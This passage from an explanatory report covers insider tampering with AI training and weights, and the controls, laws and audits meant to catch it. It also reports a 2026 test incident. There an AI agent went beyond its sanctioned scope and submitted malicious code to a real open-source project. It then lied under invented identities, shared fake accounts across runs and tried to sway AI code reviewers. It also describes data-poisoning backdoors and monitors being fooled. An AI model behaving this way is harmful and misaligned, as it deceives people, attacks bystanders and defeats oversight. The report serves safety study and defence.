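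| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Monitoring logs protected by hardware; occasional integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone with physical access; weights kept on an isolated network |

RAND put insiders and criminal groups at the same level, SL3, because defending against either takes a similar investment. But if a state was behind Jia Tan, SL3 would probably be too low to stop someone similar at an AI company, who would have an employee's access and state funding. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. Its experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

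*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's levels to the techniques and know-how that make models better. These are harder to secure than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving people only the information they need for their work. Compartmentalisation is a defence against theft, but it could also make tampering harder, since an insider who doesn't know how the filters work has to guess what will get past them.

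### Controls against tampering

Banerjee and Aarne propose controls for tampering itself. The table adds insider-risk measures from RAND and matches each control to the part of the xz campaign it most nearly answers:

| Control | How it works | What it answers in the xz campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | A second authorised person must approve changes to datasets and filters, and the release of a model | Jia Tan added the test files and built the release tarball alone |
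| Tamper-resistant logs and storage | The company keeps data on storage that nobody can overwrite, and records every change to it | Jia Tan altered the build script outside the repository, so the change left no public record |
| Signed checkpoints | The company signs approved weights and regularly checks that the model it serves matches them | The tarball did not match the repository |
| Separation of duties | Different people control different stages of the work | Jia Tan wrote code, published it and received the reports of faults |
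| Planted test samples | Staff feed known bad examples to a filter and check that it removes them | Google's tests no longer covered the part of xz that the backdoor needed |
| Insider-risk programme | The company vets staff, trains them to report concerns and monitors unusual access | Jia Tan gained authority without anyone checking who was behind the name |

Two-person approval works only if the second person can recognise a harmful change. A reviewer can realistically do this for a line of code or an unexplained swap of checkpoints, but much less so for training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another attack, called an inductive backdoor, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour has to appear in the data, because the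 model learns both from related examples. A careful reviewer could read every line of such a dataset and still approve it. Requiring approval would still help, because the insider would have to explain to someone why the data was needed.

Logs and write-once storage would help mainly after something had gone wrong. An insider who poisoned a dataset could not delete the examples, so investigators could still search them for the cause of a model's strange behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne also want companies to record where each piece of data came from and, for synthetic data, which model generated it. But somebody has to read the records to catch an insider, as the login records at ByteDance showed.

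Signed checkpoints are most useful once training is over, when the approved weights no longer change. During training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. A company could save a snapshot at each step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to require too much storage. Some rough arithmetic supports them. Take a model with 5 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, and suppose that training takes 100,000 steps:

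1. One snapshot of the weights takes 10 trillion bytes, or 10 terabytes.
2. Saving every step takes 100,000 × 10 terabytes, which is a million terabytes.
3. A full record would also need the training data for each step and the optimiser's state (the running figures that the training program uses to decide how to adjust the weights), which can be larger than the weights themselves.

Saving the weights only at every thousandth step would reduce storage to 1,000 terabytes, which a large developer could afford, but an auditor would then have to repeat the steps in between to check them. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want research into training runs that can be repeated exactly. Such runs would be the nearest equivalent of a reproducible build. Like reproducible builds, they would not expose a poisoned source.

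Planted samples, which Banerjee and Aarne call canaries, test whether someone has secretly weakened a filter. If a company plants 1,000 of them, a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of bad examples would miss about one, while a filter weakened to 99 per cent would miss about ten, a difference that would be hard to overlook. But an insider who knew what the samples looked like could make the filter catch all of them and still let real poisoned data through. Someone other than the filter's maintainers should therefore choose the samples.

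Banerjee and Aarne apply separation of duties mainly to filtering. One team might look for spam and another for hidden messages, so that no single insider understands every stage. The xz case suggests also separating duties when handling faults, because the Valgrind reports went to Jia Tan. An AI company could send reports of odd model behaviour to a group that had no part in training the model, although that group would often need the trainers' help to understand the behaviour.

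If these safeguards all fail, a company can still limit what a compromised model can do. Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring models in use, restricting their tasks and running them in isolated environments, an approach known as AI control. They also suggest that a government buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. Running a model in isolation resembles the proposal to run liblzma in a sandbox. AI control suits a coding assistant better than a model that advises officials, because bad advice does harm when someone reads it.

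### Slower work and less trust

Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of these measures impose "significant productivity taxes", which keep companies from adopting them. Researchers constantly change datasets and settings, and two-person approval would interrupt a second person each time. People who approve dozens of routine requests a day will probably stop reading them carefully, and a patient insider can add to their load by submitting many routine requests.

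RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would damage productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless a company limited access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. Protecting research secrets would be even more burdensome. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest security levels to involve restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, vetting to government standards and shielded facilities, possibly with government help.

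Compartmentalisation can also make tampering harder to spot. Banerjee and Aarne warn that it could produce worse filters and concentrate power in the few people who understand the whole process. At ByteDance, a colleague found the suspicious scripts in Tian's personal folder, which a strictly compartmentalised company might not have let them open.

Insider-risk programmes involve treating colleagues as possible threats. An integrity test, which checks whether an employee will break the rules when given the chance, treats honest people as suspects by design. Behavioural monitoring would have the same trouble with false alarms as the tools for spotting suspicious open source contributors, and employees who resent it may become less willing to report a real concern. These drawbacks are hard to measure, but they are a good reason to begin with controls on data and releases, which apply to everyone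 without treating anyone as a suspect.

### When the insider is in charge

All six controls depend on somebody being able to refuse, which may not be possible when the insider is an executive. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives may override controls and also influence the internal reviews meant to restrain them. A second person's approval means little if their job depends on the person seeking it. An executive may not need to override a control openly, because an urgent deadline is a plausible reason to skip a check.

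A company can make this harder by giving veto power to people the executive cannot easily dismiss. At SL4, RAND calls for a security team with authority to put security first even when others in the company object, and for vetting investors and others in positions of influence. A company could also use software that requires two approvals and allows no one to override them, but somebody has to administer that software. Internal controls can probably do little more against a determined chief executive than increase the number of people who would have to cooperate or keep quiet. That is still useful because any of them could report the executive to the board or a regulator.

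### What the law requires

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) is a law that deals directly with insiders who alter weights. Its main duties apply to companies that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

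The wording clearly covers an employee who swaps a checkpoint. It less clearly covers one who poisons the training data, because an authorised training run would then change the weights. It does not appear to cover the standing instructions that someone at xAI changed in 2025, since those are not weights. The law also sets no minimum standard for these practices. A company must describe what it does, do what it has described and not make materially false statements about it, but two companies could comply with very different levels of protection.

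The duty to report incidents is narrower. A company must tell the state within 15 days about an unauthorised modification of weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". This clause would not cover a planted backdoor that was found before anyone was hurt, as the xz backdoor was. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That might include some secret loyalties, though probably not a simple backdoor. The state keeps individual reports confidential but must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

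In the European Union, the AI Act sets binding duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice offers companies a way to meet them. The code's security commitment, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, mainly concerns unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft. But its measures also include background checks, the safeguard that failed at KnowBe4, to protect models from people who seek a job in order to abuse it. That threat closely matches Jia Tan's approach.

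Under the code, companies should also check training data for signs of tampering, train staff to recognise insider threats and periodically test staff integrity. The background checks cover people who might get access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access, so they could miss someone who can edit training data but has no access to the weights. Companies may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims. They must describe their security to the EU's AI Office, but they need regular outside security reviews only where their own expertise is inadequate. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. That exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little, but a model that has been tampered with can harm its users even when better models are available.

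The US government has relied more on voluntary arrangements. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary process for national security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. According to AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), the administration required AI companies in October to report security incidents but did not specify penalties. If that rule covers tampering that has not yet hurt anyone, it would fill the main gap in California's reporting duty.

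Three bills in Congress would go further, but none had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. These evaluators could in principle examine training records as well as test finished models, which would give them a much better chance of finding a planted behaviour.

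The law on punishing an insider is also unsettled. Banerjee and Aarne think the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but the judge in the Ding case found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit one. In other cases, prosecutors would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether that law covers employees who subvert a model using access their employer gave them.

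### What developers promise and who checks

Leading developers began publishing safety frameworks before any law required them to. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework that December. Each document describes the precautions the company says it will take at different levels of model capability. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it noted that such frameworks had become normal practice among major developers, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

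The newest promises come from an accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that describes the accord as nonbinding. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same by 31 December, with no penalty for missing the date. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

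These commitments differ in how much evidence supports them:

| Commitment | Promised | Reported as done | Checked by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger review of changes to Grok's instructions | xAI promised it in May 2025, after someone had bypassed the existing review | xAI said it had reversed the unauthorised change of February 2025 | Users could see Grok's answers, but not how xAI reviewed changes |
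| Basic protection of research secrets | Varies by company | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers might already have it | Their study did not audit companies |
| Safety monitoring under the White House accord | Internal teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Not yet due | The auditors are meant to do this |

Whether the new auditors could find tampering will depend on their access. Anthropic's auditing game suggests they should be able to examine the weights and training data. To look for an insider, they would also need the change logs and the list of people who can override an approval. They would have to choose which changes to examine instead of accepting the company's selection. The public may not learn how much of this access the auditors get. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that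 many details of the federal safety process remained confidential.

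## 2026: AI agents that submit code and AI agents that review it

Two-person approval relies on one person writing a change and another reading it. At the leading AI developers, AI now writes most of the code and may also come to do much of the checking. An AI agent could therefore be in Jia Tan's position, offering code to people who must decide whether to trust it, or in Collin's, deciding whether to accept it. In July 2026, an agent in a British government test offered malicious code to a real open source project and invented people to vouch for it.

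### Nineteen actions on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. An agent had to break into the network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran seven models 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

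Most of the 19 actions belonged to one agent's sustained effort, so counting runs is more informative than counting actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

The test conditions made this much more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. Some of the instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of 10 runs with this error. Agents also went out of bounds in some runs where the instructions were correct, so the error doesn't fully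 explain their behavior.

The programmer Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. That seems fair about the hacking, but the agents' lying is harder to dismiss because AISI had never before seen a model try to manipulate real people in its tests.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried the permitted methods and failed. It then noticed that a machine on the test network contacted GitHub, and picked a repository that it wrongly connected with the task. The repository belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test. The agent opened an account and proposed a change that it described as a crash fix but that contained malicious code. It also emailed both maintainers under invented names.

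A bystander suspected the code, opened it in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malware. The code worked and briefly gave the agent access to that environment. The agent then denied the accusation and used a second account to claim that someone else had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. Willison reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning, which shows that it planned to wait a few minutes so that the second message would look independent. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

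The maintainer refused the change. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff received an alert about unusual traffic leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within an hour. The most serious run had apparently already ended by itself. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the model used up its text allowance while still pressing the maintainers. The alert prevented further trouble, but the bystander and the maintainer had already stopped this attack. AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

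### Telling the model that the target was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 often described the maintainers as "personas" belonging to the exercise. If the model was simply mistaken, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

On a long task, an agent periodically condenses its record into notes and works from those. The researchers took the notes from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

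After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its attack rate did not fall, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in every sample.

An explicit prohibition had much more effect. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only three of 25 samples, or 12 per cent, though with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. Anthropic found something similar in September when it investigated four other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. One of the models, Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Its attack rate dropped significantly when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear rule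 against involving outsiders might therefore have prevented most of what happened in July, but it would be a poor safeguard on its own.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. All 15 arguments supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. The bias might also come from experience, since exercises of this kind usually are simulated. Anthropic's hypothesis is "momentum", meaning that the model's notes and earlier actions imply that someone has already approved its course. These explanations are compatible,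 and none requires the model to have had any aim beyond finishing its task.

### Newer models

AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could finish a security exercise by attacking an outsider's software. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through them:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
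| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mainly because it ran into difficulties, so a more capable model with the same dispositions might have gone further. OpenAI's rates rose with each new model in the table. However, GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs the model correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

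Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better, and that newer models also started the attack far less often in the company's own replays. Anthropic thinks better training may be responsible. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2 per cent of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The tests cannot distinguish the effect of better training from that of recognising a test, and audits for planted behaviour face the same difficulty.

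### Thirty-four hours against 28 months

Jia Tan worked for 28 months before adding the malicious files. The timeline of Mythos 5's attack covers 34.5 hours, so Jia Tan's preparation alone took about 590 times as long. The agent had no record of useful work when it asked strangers to trust its account, and its first contribution was malicious.

Both campaigns also apparently used false supporters, although the ones in 2022 asked for a new maintainer rather than vouching for a particular piece of code. Both used a repair as cover. Jia Tan answered the Valgrind reports with a fix that did not address their real cause. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 called the problem in its code an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct it while trying to put the malicious part back.

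One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. Investigators still don't know whether Jia Tan was one person or several. In this case, several runs of a model shared false identities without anyone arranging it.

The incident is weaker evidence about deliberate infiltration. Nobody had asked Mythos 5 to deceive a maintainer. It was trying to finish an exercise rather than gain lasting access, so it had no reason to spend two years being helpful. An operator who wanted a patient attack would presumably ask for one, and could give the agent a plan and a list of suitable projects.

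### Does AI make patience cheap?

Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* repeats an argument from Fastcode, another technology site, that language models can keep up the conversations, run the accounts that apply pressure and write the harmless patches that build a reputation. One operator could do this in dozens of projects at once. Fastcode also claims that AI has cut the time needed from three years to months or even weeks.

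The claim about numbers is more convincing than the claim about speed. Jia Tan made only a few hundred commits in more than two years, so writing patches probably took little of that time. Collin had to see that his helper would stay, and a newcomer who did two years' work in three weeks would look strange. AI would therefore mean less work for the attacker each month, but it would not shorten the wait by much.

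If waiting takes little effort, an operator could still gain a great deal by running many false contributors at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a helpful false contributor has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a maintainer and a 2 per cent chance of exposure. If outcomes are independent across contributors, an operator with 50 of them has a 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or 92 per cent, chance that at least one becomes a maintainer. The chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 64 per cent.

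The value of the scheme then depends on whether exposing one account leads to the others. Fifty accounts run by the same model might share habits of phrasing, working hours or technical traces, and an investigator who found one could search for the rest. If the operator kept the accounts separate, each discovery would expose only one. The July agent was bad at keeping its accounts separate, since its second appeared minutes after the first needed help.

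One of several Techdirt readers who raised objections in the comments, posting as Thad, argued that chatbots could not keep a story straight from one answer to the next, let alone for years. That objection is weaker now. Mythos 5 kept up two connected identities for much of a day and a half, and agents that work from notes can resume an identity that another run began. Nobody has yet shown that an AI persona can stay helpful and consistent for years, but agents this capable have not existed long enough to try.

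Another reader pointed out that organisations with large budgets, including states, could always have hired people to do this. AI that lowers the cost of a long operation would matter more to criminals and smaller governments, or to a state that wanted to run a hundred operations like Jia Tan's instead of one.

A better objection is that maintainers have become suspicious of strangers, which should stop many crude attempts like the one in July. AISI credits "caution around AI-generated code" with helping to stop the worst outcomes then, and the bystander who opened the code in isolation was cautious. But a patient contributor whose first hundred patches are good would probably get past this suspicion, because it is strongest at the first contribution and a long campaign is meant to outlast it. By February 2024, Jia Tan was familiar to anyone who used xz.

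### Who reads the code?

An agent inside a company does not have to win a stranger's trust, because the company has given it the work. An anonymous reader of Techdirt noted that an AI infiltrator would not need much skill with people if its co-workers were also AI. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. This result is mildly reassuring about what models do unprompted, but it is little evidence about an insider who instructs an agent to hide something, or who has already tampered with the model that writes the code.

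People have been slow to notice what agents do. AISI's agents were active from 25 July, but the alert came only on 28 July, from general network monitoring not designed to watch the test. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, and the company didn't find out until August. Its earlier search had covered about 141,000 records of agents' work but missed the set that contained this incident.

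Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. A person spending five minutes on each flagged record would have needed more than 400 years of full-time work. Only AI could have done this reading, so companies will have to rely on it for much of their checking. But finding four incidents that the company already knew about is a small test, so it is uncertain how much the scan missed.

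Anthropic also checked whether its automatic monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied closely:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that can block an agent while it works | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Filters supplied with Fable 5, a publicly released model | Would have blocked all three |
| Filters in the coding product Claude Code | Would have blocked two of three |
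| Monitors that read an agent's reasoning afterwards | Caught two and missed the one involving Mythos 5 |

Three incidents are too few to give a detection rate, and even a perfect rate would mean little without the rate of false alarms. The incident the monitor missed is more informative. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly stating that its surroundings were simulated, and this reasoning persuaded the monitor too. The monitor made the mistake of relying on an account from the party under review, as Fedora's developers did in 2024 when they accepted Jia Tan's explanation of the Valgrind errors.

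A reviewer might do better without that account. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. In AISI's replays, too, the model often answered a direct question correctly while continuing to do the wrong thing. These results suggest giving a proposed change to a fresh copy of the model and withholding the first copy's explanation. But an agent's reasoning can also contain the best evidence against it, so a company would probably want one reviewer with the reasoning and one without.

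AI reviewers can also become targets. According to XenoSpectrum, in five of the eight other Mythos 5 runs that Anthropic examined, the model anticipated that an AI would check its code and tried to influence the verdict. Human reviewers can be misled too, but they don't normally mistake text in the code for instructions from their employer, as an AI reviewer can.

These monitors were looking for agents that misbehaved openly, whereas Jia Tan's changes looked like routine maintenance. GPT-5's comparison of two versions of liblzma is closer to what a reviewer would need to do, but it involved only one library and relied on a clean copy, which a company reviewing new code doesn't have. If the company uses the same model to write and review code, anyone who has planted a behaviour in that model may have compromised both the writing and the review. Reviewing with another developer's model would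 help, as would keeping a person responsible for the few changes that affect training data, filters and releases.
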